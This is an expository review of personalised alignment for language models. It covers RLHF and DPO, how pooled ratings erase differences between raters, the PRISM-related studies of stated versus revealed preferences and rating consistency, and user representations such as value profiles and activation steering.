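# Personalised alignment of language models and the problem of attributing differences between raters

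## How a language model learns from ratings, and what pooling them loses

Personalised alignment means training or steering a language model to suit one person's preferences instead of the average of many people's. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) still called it an emerging research direction in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*. The usual practice is to collect judgements from many raters (people who score or compare a model's responses) and train one model on all of them. This practice discards the record of who gave which rating, and personalisation needs that record.

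A second problem is that the ratings alone do not show why raters differ. Two people may score the same model differently because of their cultures, their tastes, the questions they asked it, or chance.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents to guess the next token, a word or piece of a word. This stage, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave an example in French, a request for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, responded with three more story assignments of the same sort, which is a reasonable guess at what follows such a sentence on a web page.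 InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had tuned on human judgements, wrote the story. (The researchers chose the prompt to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

The tuning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had three steps. First, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote good responses to prompts, the texts a user types in, and the model learned to imitate these responses. Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI used such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. Raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters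 to that of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers now train many skills on tasks with checkable answers, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that must pass a test. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what remains for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Two competent raters can disagree on such questions without either making a mistake.

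### The reward model and its formula

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Raters supply comparisons, not numbers, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees prompt x prefers response A to response B. On the right, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The gap is the log odds of the preference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. Because predictions depend only on gaps, adding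 five points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward has no meaning as an absolute grade.

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average loss over the whole dataset. When a rater chooses A over B, the loss is −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ). This formula includes the prompt and the two responses but not the rater's identity.

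Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward of the language model's responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this stage. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model can move towards text unlike what raters judged, where the reward model is unreliable, or end up producing only a few high-scoring responses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any given reward, they noted, the best language model under the penalty has a known form. It takes the probability that the starting model gave to a response, multiplies it by e raised to the power r/β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the language model itself,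 as β times the log of the ratio between new and old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only reward gaps, so that last term cancels. What remains is the standard loss of Direct Preference Optimisation, or DPO:

L(π; π₀) = −E [ log σ( β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) ) ]

- π is the language model in training, and π(A | x) is the probability it gives to response A after prompt x.
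- π₀ is the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the model as it stood before this stage.
- A is the response the rater preferred and B the one the rater rejected.
- β is a positive number; the larger it is, the closer π stays to π₀.
- E stands for the average over all comparisons (x, A, B) in the dataset, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function from before.

Minimising this loss makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the reference model. The updates are strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than the older procedure, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and also leaves out the rater.

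### Two raters who disagree

Suppose two raters each compare short and long answers to the same questions many times. The first prefers the short answer 90% of the time, the second 10% of the time. A reward model fitted to the first rater alone learns a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.2, in favour of the short answer. One fitted to the second alone learns a gap of −2.2. If we pool equal numbers of comparisons from each, the short answer wins half the time and the gap is ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. Under DPO, a gap of zero means that the tuned model keeps the reference model's odds of short against long answers, so it learns neither rater's preference.

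The fit is correct, because 50% accurately summarises the pooled data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) state formally in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the target of pooled training is the average of the raters' individual preference probabilities. Two raters who ignore length and choose at random would also produce 50%, and more anonymous pairwise comparisons would not distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general theorem by Qin and colleagues that, when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, and rankings of at least three responses are needed. Here, labelling each choice with the rater who made it would also distinguish the two cases, after a dozen or so comparisons per person.

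Pooling distorts the output more when raters split unevenly. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. The gap between the pooled scores for the two kinds of response is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Fine-tuning divides that gap by β before applying it to the model's odds. With β at 0.1, the odds of a direct response rise about 58-fold, so a model that began by giving both kinds equally often ends up direct 98% of the time. If the developer had happened to recruit raters in the opposite proportions, the model would give careful caveats 98% of the time instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference", only a score that depends on who was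 sampled, how they gave their labels and which loss the developer chose.

Pooling ratings also loses information about how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the ratings but is not available to the reward model. They prove that, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In their example, a chatbot advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority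 slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant to afford college.

Numerical scores can express how strong a preference is, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting raters' true utilities by ordinary regression would recover their average. But real scores also depend on how each rater uses the scale. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to each rater, starts from this difference, which means that one person's 70 on a 0-100 scale may be another's 90. Pooling such scores without correction produces a model that fits an average rater who matches no actual one.

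With three or more responses, pooled preferences can be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues work through a cycle with these two-thirds majorities. Matching each majority would require a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.7, but the gaps around any closed loop of rewards must sum to zero. The best single reward therefore scores all three responses the same. A reward model that draws finer distinctions between responses does not avoid the problem, because it also reveals more such conflicts. In experiments on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The same mathematics applies to DPO.

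How much pooling loses in practice depends on how much raters differ, and the InstructGPT data give some support for pooling. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, so most of what they learned was evidently common to the contractors. But the contractors had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same written instructions, and they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were labelled by just one contractor to save money, so the data cannot show whether others would have disagreed.

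### One person, a group, or everybody

A developer who stops treating raters as interchangeable has to decide whom the model should suit. If the model adapts to each individual, the first rater above gets short answers and the second gets long ones. This requires a rater profile for each person, which is the information on record about them and may include demographics, self-described values, stated preferences and past ratings.

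Tuning a model to a group differs from tuning it to an individual, though the two are easily confused. If seventy of a hundred nurses share the first rater's taste and thirty share the second's, the group will choose the short answer 66% of the time, and a model tuned to nurses will favour short answers for all hundred. That model serves the thirty worse than one that favours neither short nor long answers. Group tuning still pools ratings, but from fewer people, and it helps an individual only to the extent that the group's members have similar preferences.

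The collective target is one model for everybody. Its answers might be of medium length, follow the majority of raters, or give some raters' preferences extra weight, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest for text that disproportionately affects a minority. Ordinary pooled training also produces one model for everybody, but nobody deliberately chose its rule for combining raters' preferences.

Gârbacea argues that models should be aligned to individual users, within safety limits that stay the same for everyone, because the "average user" of pooled training is not a real person. This argument is persuasive for the length of an answer or its level of technical detail, since the reader bears nearly all the consequences. It is weaker when other people bear the consequences. Ouyang and colleagues proposed models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, but warned that such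 models might still affect the wider society.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, list personalised alignment and collective outcomes as separate aims that human feedback can serve. Their dataset links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile, and they name two uses for that link, personalisation and the "attribution of sample artefacts". Attribution means deciding what caused a pattern in the ratings. A sample artefact is a pattern that comes from who was recruited or what they happened to rate, and that would not recur in a new sample. Researchers can use the same record that allows personalisation to compare raters and look for the causes of their differences. Personalisation also makes this search necessary, because a model fitted to one person's ratings will reproduce whatever shaped them, including a habit of scoring high, an odd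 choice of prompts, or luck.

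## Stated preferences, ratings in context, and answers with no settled preference behind them

A developer can use two kinds of evidence to fit a model to one person. A stated preference is what the person says they generally want from a model, such as "be blunt with me". A contextual preference is what the person shows by scoring or choosing particular responses. Developers usually take both as signs of a settled preference, which the person held before anyone asked and will still hold later. Researchers cannot observe a settled preference directly, so they can only check whether a person's statements fit their ratings, and whether either stays the same when they ask again.

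Suppose someone asks for blunt answers but scores gentle ones higher. Whether a model would suit this person better by following the request or by training on the scores depends on why the two disagree. PRISM is a good place to look for reasons, because Kirk and colleagues collected both stated preferences and ratings from the same people.

### What PRISM's participants stated and scored

In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Participants began with a survey about their background, their values and their experience with language models. They also wrote a "constitution", two to five sentences setting out the principles a model should follow whatever the task. These texts averaged 46 words, and their most common adjective was "factual", with "accurate" a distant second.

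Participants then used sliders to show how far they agreed that particular attributes of a model were important. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but the interface hid the number so that people would not anchor on it. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Opinion was far more divided on whether it matters that a model's responses reflect one's values, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26 in a nearly bell-shaped distribution. In a bell curve with that mean and spread, about 44% of people fall on the disagreeing half of the scale. A good part of the sample therefore did not say that they wanted responses that reflect their values, which personalised alignment is often meant to provide.

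After the survey, the researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. This produced 8,011 conversations. The participant typed an opening prompt, and up to four models, chosen at random from 21, responded. The participant scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two alternative responses at each turn, which the participant also scored. At the end, participants returned to their favourite opening response and rated how well the model had performed on each attribute from the survey and how much that attribute had mattered to their choice.

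The researchers told the models to keep responses to about 50 words so that raters would not simply reward length, but the responses averaged 89 words, and length may still have influenced the scores. The scores also cluster at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, where the slider stays if nobody moves it. A 50 may therefore reflect a lukewarm opinion or no opinion.

### How far the statements predict the scores

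Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the importance scores from the survey and the attribute scores from the conversations. How much a person said an attribute mattered in general did little to predict how much they would say it had mattered to an actual choice.

They suggest several reasons, using safety as an example. People may struggle to say what they want in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers would like to hear. They may care about safety but find none of the responses safe. Their conversations may never have touched on anything dangerous. The task may also have changed what they wanted, since a person who cares about safety might still enjoy talking to an "anti-woke" model for the length of a study. The design probably contributed too. Participants gave attribute scores only to the response they had liked best, so these scores cluster near 100,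 as do the stated scores for factuality, fluency and helpfulness. When nearly everyone gives high scores both times, the correlation can be low even if people meant what they said.

Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, returned to the same data and examined the overall scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 responses. Chen measured each surveyed attribute both by how strong other participants perceived a model to be on it and by a text proxy computed from the wording of the response. Participants who prioritised an attribute favoured responses from models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on the text proxy. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not covered, were at least as strongly associated with scores as the proxies were.

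Part of this gap may arise because the proxies are poor measures of creativity or helpfulness. That is still a problem for personalisation, because a developer who reads in a profile that someone values creativity has to turn the word into something a computer can reward. Chen's result suggests that people share an impression of what the statement means, but that the computed measure fails to capture it.

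### Choosing among the answers on offer

People can show a preference only among the responses they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model's candidate answers are all secular, their choices won't reveal this difference.

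To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite among four responses to each. The researchers had curated three of the four, two expressing opposed values (traditional against secular, for instance, or security against self-expression) and one striking a balance. Choices varied widely within every country, much more than the ordinary answers of 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to one prompt, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average.

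Zhang and colleagues then tested what this means for PRISM. They replaced the human raters with an automated judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional values, and trained models on its choices among the original PRISM responses. The trained models did little better than chance against the untrained ones. The judge's choices carried almost no information about its preference because the responses hardly differed in the relevant way. The researchers then asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" and repeated the training. This time the trained models won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data and picked the winners, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a rater's choices but not whether people would like the result.

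They used this method of writing responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, against 6 and 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how different people choose between identical options. PRISM offers few such cases, since its participants wrote their own prompts. Participants also explained their choice in writing in 44% of the comparisons. Such an explanation falls somewhere between a constitution and a score, because it is a stated preference about a concrete case.

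### Asking again after two years

In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back for *PRISM-X*, a comparison of personalised and unpersonalised models, and 530 took part. By then, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. The researchers showed each participant their own constitution from 2023 and gave them a chance to revise it, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it still reflected their preferences. When the researchers sorted the wishes in the old and new texts into clusters, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

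Yet 46.8% of the participants also edited their text. Kirk and colleagues describe these edits as small, with an average edit distance (the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced) of 121. But 121 characters is about twenty words, and the original statements averaged 46 words, so the average edit was not trivial. People may have added a new wish without withdrawing the old ones, which would explain why so many both endorsed their statement and changed it.

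The 92% also comes from an easy test. Approving one's own words is easier than producing them again, and the researchers did not ask participants to write a new constitution to compare with the first. A wish for factual, polite answers is also unlikely to change over time. About two thirds of the original participants did not return, and their views may have changed more.

Judgements of particular models were less steady, even within a single sitting. After each set of conversations in PRISM-X, participants scored four models from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. In 68.8% of trials, participants gave their highest score to the model they ranked first. Guessing would have produced a match in 25%, so the answers contained information, but in almost a third of trials the favourite depended on whether participants were scoring or ranking.

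### Ratings that change when the response does not

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings have no preference behind them. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated poorly with their own answers at another time. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, which they illustrate with cases from PRISM where one person scored the same response more than once.

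| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example and scores | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A standard greeting in response to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the questions and interpret with caution |
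| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A model that only repeated the user's prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | A model that agreed with a user's condemnation of insurrection leaders: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

To find unstable ratings, they searched PRISM for pairs in which one person had rated responses to nearly identical prompts. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. However, the search did not require the responses to match. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those had both responses from the same model. In the other 71 pairs the person was scoring two different responses, so giving them different scores was not inconsistent.

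Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 strict cases by hand. They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artefacts and one a genuine preference. They had selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so the 57% is not the share of non-attitudes among all of PRISM's ratings, and they acknowledge that their method cannot estimate base rates. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the non-attitude class.

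Even the "Hello" example has other possible explanations. One of its three scores is 50, the value the software recorded when a participant left the slider alone. If that happened here, the score is a measurement artefact by the researchers' own definitions. PRISM's participants also scored responses side by side, so a plain greeting may look better next to a garbled response than next to a warmer one.

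Another figure in the paper suggests far more instability. For the median PRISM rater, 56.4% of similar pairs had conflicting scores, although the rate over all pairs together was 19.9%. The median probably comes from a larger pool of pairs. At the same similarity threshold, the paper's appendix lists 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of these conflict. The paper does not explain why the two pools differ. A single pool could also produce both figures if a few unusually consistent raters supplied most of the pairs. For example, if nine raters have two pairs each, one of them conflicting, and a tenth has 82 pairs, of which eight conflict, the median rate is 50% and the overall rate is 17%.

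PRISM's totals suggest that the larger pool consists of pairs of rival responses to the same prompt. Participants scored roughly 30,000 responses to their 8,011 opening prompts, which makes about 42,000 such pairs. If these are the pairs in the appendix, a 15-point gap doesn't indicate instability, because it shows only that the rater liked one model's answer better than another's, as the task required. The 56.4% figure would then not be evidence that the typical rater lacks stable preferences.

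The second dataset in their paper, PluriHarms, provides a cleaner test. In it, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and for these pairs they counted every rating, including the consistent ones. In 70.8% of 281 cases a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. Differences that large made up 5% of cases for a harmless question about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24.2% for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave the first wording of the reactor request 100 and the second 0. Most raters, then, were fairly consistent, and large differences were most common on technical subjects that few of them can have known much about.

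Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency here by comparing how much a person's scores vary within one theme with how much a random selection of that person's scores varies. A careful rater who separates mild from severe prompts on the same theme would also count as inconsistent, so the change does not show that the new verdicts are better.

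### A weak preference or none

Inconsistent choices can still reveal a preference. In random-utility models, which include Bradley-Terry, a person's liking for each option fluctuates around an average, and they choose whichever option they like more at the time. Someone who picks A over B on 75% of occasions has a weak but real preference, which Bradley-Terry represents as a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Yet their choices on any two occasions will agree with a probability of only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%.

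A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is consistent with this. People compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. One would expect that rate if everyone had an 80% chance of choosing one particular response in each pair. Agreement was 73.9% where the person had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". People may therefore have some sense of which of their preferences are weak, although the difference could be due to chance, since the two groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons. The researchers still excluded the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model.

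Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences and agree that training on a 75% preference can be defensible. They object that random-utility models do not distinguish constructed preferences from two other cases. In the first, the rater has no preference for the variation to reveal. In the second, the ratings vary with something a model should not learn, such as the wording of a question or the order of the responses.

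For pooled training, bias from wording is a more serious problem than random answers, which cancel out in a large enough pool. The bias remains however much data is added, because more data of the same kind has the same bias.

Random answers also harm a personalised model, because one person supplies too few of them to average out. Someone who chooses at random between a blunt and a gentle response three times has a one-in-four chance of picking the same style every time, and a model fitted to these choices may mistake chance for a preference. Checking for this is cheap when each rater does a lot of work. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items in a large project would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a reliable estimate of one rater's consistency, and the median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons in total.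 An ordinary chatbot user is unlikely to answer that many repeated items.

### Someone who asks for blunt answers

The person who asks for bluntness and then gives gentle responses high scores may not have been shown a blunt one. In that case, the developer can learn from the scores only which gentle response they liked best, and needs to show them a properly blunt one. Alternatively, the gentle responses may have been longer. Longer responses tend to score higher across PRISM, so a fair comparison would hold length constant.

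The word "blunt" may also have misled the developer. It could mean harsh, or it could mean brief and free of hedging, which a kind answer can also be. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeating the question would not expose this kind of misunderstanding, because the person would score the same way each time. Asking them to explain a choice, as Zhang and colleagues did, might expose it.

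Another possibility is that the person wants bluntness about a draft report and gentleness about a bereavement. In that case the request was incomplete, and the model has to learn when each style applies. Kirk and colleagues anticipated such cases and invited participants to describe in their constitutions how a model should adapt to different contexts. If the person's scores reverse when they rate the same responses again, the scores are weak evidence against the request, and a developer would do better to follow what the person asked for.

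The hardest case is a person who keeps preferring the gentle answer over a blunt one of equal length, yet still stands by the request. This person seems to have two settled preferences, one about how they want a model to treat them and one about what they enjoy reading. Such a person is easy to imagine given the PRISM-X results. Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade the responses for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held constant, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale. The measured trait closest to bluntness was opinionatedness, meaning committing to a clear position instead of hedging, and it had no detectable effect. Collecting more ratings from this person would only confirm that they like gentle answers, and the developer would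 still not know whether to honour the request.

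## Steering a finished model with a description of the user

The easiest way to follow a user's request for blunt answers is to include it in the model's input at the start of every conversation. This requires no training, and the user can drop the request at any time. The request is one kind of user representation, which is the text, vector or set of weights that carries information about whose preferences a model should follow. All users share one trained model, and the developer changes only the text before a user's question or, in activation steering, the numbers the model computes while producing each word.

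*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tried several representations on one request. The person asking has won a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, with no boss and complete freedom over the work. But they also organise medication deliveries and lifts for three older neighbours, and feed their sister's newborn twins in the late evening. Others could step in, but it would be a scramble and might cause some small harms. The person asks how to think about what matters most.

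A language model wrote this dilemma. Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired it with the profile of a survey participant who put achievement, self-direction and control over resources well above their other values. Given only the request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recommended staying at home.

### Four descriptions of one person

Demographic facts are the least useful description of a user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave the model the participant's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity, and prompted it to use them where relevant. The model's advice was still to put off the residency, because neighbours and family relied on this person. Someone's age and ethnicity reveal little about how they would weigh a career against a family duty. Relying on them is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group.

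A person's own instructions are better evidence, because the person chose them. If the participant had once written "keep it short and pick a side", the answer would become shorter and firmer, but the model would have no more reason to favour the residency. An instruction such as "I want to put my work first this year" would give it a reason. However, people write these instructions before they know what they will ask, so they may leave out the one that matters for a given question.

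A model may also fail to follow an instruction it has been given. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, asked a model tuned with DPO how to liven up a party. The model suggested hiring a bartender when the prompt described the user as sober, and gave ten ideas when the prompt said the user wanted a short list. Ordinary comparison data contain no description of the rater, so the model had not been trained to use one.

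Balepur and colleagues therefore added descriptions to existing data. For each response in a comparison, they had a larger model write one sentence describing the kind of person who would prefer it. One prompt asked whether brownies would be all right for a school cake drive. The winning answer just said yes, which would suit someone who values simplicity. The losing answer added that the brownies might need individual packaging, which would suit someone practical. When GPT-4o was given a persona written by Llama-3.1-405B and both responses, it picked the intended response 91% of the time.

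A small model trained on the comparisons with these inferred personas attached became better at following personas, including ones that ten people wrote for themselves. This training changes the weights once, for everybody, and a one-sentence description is then enough to adapt the model to a new person. However, the method uses no information about the actual rater, so an inferred persona is only a guess at why somebody might like an answer, which may not be why this rater did.

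A summary of past ratings records what someone has liked. For the participant, it might read "scores short answers highly, dislikes hedging, often prefers ambitious career advice". The last item would probably push the answer towards the residency, even if the participant had liked those earlier answers for another reason, such as their length.

Inferring a profile of values also means guessing why the person liked what they liked. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not have to guess, because their participants had completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. With the full profile in the prompt, the model recommended taking the residency and cited the participant's emphasis on achievement and self-direction, although the prompt had told it not to name the values. It also seems to have taken "face", Schwartz's term for protecting one's public image, to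 mean face-to-face relationships.

### Compressing ratings into a value profile

Most users will never fill in a values questionnaire. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead derives profiles from ratings, using two language models. The encoder receives some of a rater's past ratings and writes a list of values or beliefs that the rater may hold. The decoder then predicts how the rater will judge a new item, with this list as its only information about the rater.

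Sorensen and colleagues left the encoder as it was and trained the decoder on half of the raters. They tested it on the other half, so the decoder had to handle a new person from the text alone. They measured a description's usable information as the amount by which it lowers the decoder's average loss:

usable information = L(no description) − L(with description)

The loss L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person chose. On OpinionQA, a set of American opinion-survey questions, the loss was 0.987 with no description, 0.870 with a value profile and 0.829 with up to 32 of the rater's past ratings in the prompt. The profile lowered the loss by 0.117 and the past ratings lowered it by 0.158, so the profile kept 74% of the information in the ratings.

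| Dataset and task | Accuracy with no description | With a value profile | With past ratings | Information kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, survey opinions | 52.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar, hate speech | 70.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES, toxicity of chatbot conversations | 71.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism, moral judgements | 59.2% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

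The best figure needs a caveat because it comes from ValuePrism, where Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a rater, which a text about values can naturally describe. For human raters, the profiles kept 71 to 76% of the accuracy gained from using the full set of past ratings, and that gain was only 5 to 10 percentage points.

They also tested a version of PRISM with only about 8,000 choices, where a profile raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.4%. By the same formula, the profile kept 220% of the information in the ratings behind it. This figure is mostly a sign that the dataset was too small to measure either quantity well, although a summary can make evidence easier for the decoder to use.

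Sorensen and colleagues next asked how many profiles a population needs. They took 100 profiles and computed how well each one predicted each rater's known ratings. Then they searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the best predictions when each rater was assigned the best-fitting profile in the set. Raters don't need to have judged any of the same items, because the method compares them by how well the profiles predict their ratings.

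In DICES, two shared profiles kept 60% of the information and eight kept 93%, compared with 71% for individual profiles. The eight shared profiles probably did better because the researchers chose each rater's profile by checking it against their known ratings, whereas nobody checked what the encoder wrote about an individual. If so, some of the loss from individual profiles comes from the encoder's poor guesses rather than the limits of text. For hate speech, eight shared profiles kept only 46%, compared with 76% for individual ones, so those raters did not fall into a few types.

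The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping. Two clusters beat a grouping by country in DICES, and four beat a grouping by political ideology in OpinionQA and by the importance of religion for hate speech. In OpinionQA the clusters largely matched ideology. With two clusters, one contained almost only self-described conservatives. In DICES they cut across every demographic category, and the two texts differed mainly in how much offensive language the rater would tolerate. The comparison favours the clusters in one respect, because a developer needs some of a person's ratings to assign them to a cluster but can know their demographic group before they rate anything.

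### Adding a vector while the model writes

Activation steering dispenses with the text. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. To build a steering vector, a developer runs the model on prompts followed by responses that people liked and records the activations at a chosen layer. The developer does the same for disliked responses, averages each set and subtracts:

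v = average h(liked) − average h(disliked)

While the model writes a new answer, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations, h′ for the altered ones, and α for the steering strength. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on liked responses and (1, 1) on disliked ones. The vector would be (2, 0), and with α at 0.5 the developer would add 1 to the first activation at each step and leave the second unchanged. *SteerX* (2025) describes two families of personal steering methods, which derive the vector differently but add it in the same way.

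The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the liked responses were also longer, the vector will push the model towards longer responses. *FleetPilot* (2026) makes the general point that such a contrast may not isolate the user's preference.

*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested steering on PRISM with Llama-3.1-8B. Diaconescu built four shared vectors, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. Each user got a personal mixture of the four, with weights based on how strongly an automatic classifier detected each trait in the responses that user had scored low.

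The main test of personalisation used 197 records, each with one preferred and one less preferred response. Diaconescu checked whether steering raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the other. Personal vectors did so in 59.9% of records, against 50% expected by chance, and one vector shared by everybody did so in 54.3%. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the personal result is nearly three standard errors above chance, but it is also the best result from several steering strengths, which inflates it. Diaconescu warns that the gap between the personal and shared vectors is within sampling error. The thesis therefore offers some evidence that steering moves a model towards responses people liked, but little evidence that fitting the vector to each person helped.

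A second version learned each user's weights from the complete history of choices in PRISM, which would include the choices being tested. It still reached only 55.3%.

Steering also damages the text when the strength, α, is too large. Diaconescu measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. With the shared vector, perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 48,581 at a strength of 2.0, where the answers became repetitive loops. Each altered token affects the ones after it, so the disturbance accumulates. At a strength of 0.6, the model did as well as before on a test of general knowledge. The thesis's summary of results gives no perplexity for the setting that produced the 59.9%, so the effect of that setting on fluency is unclear.

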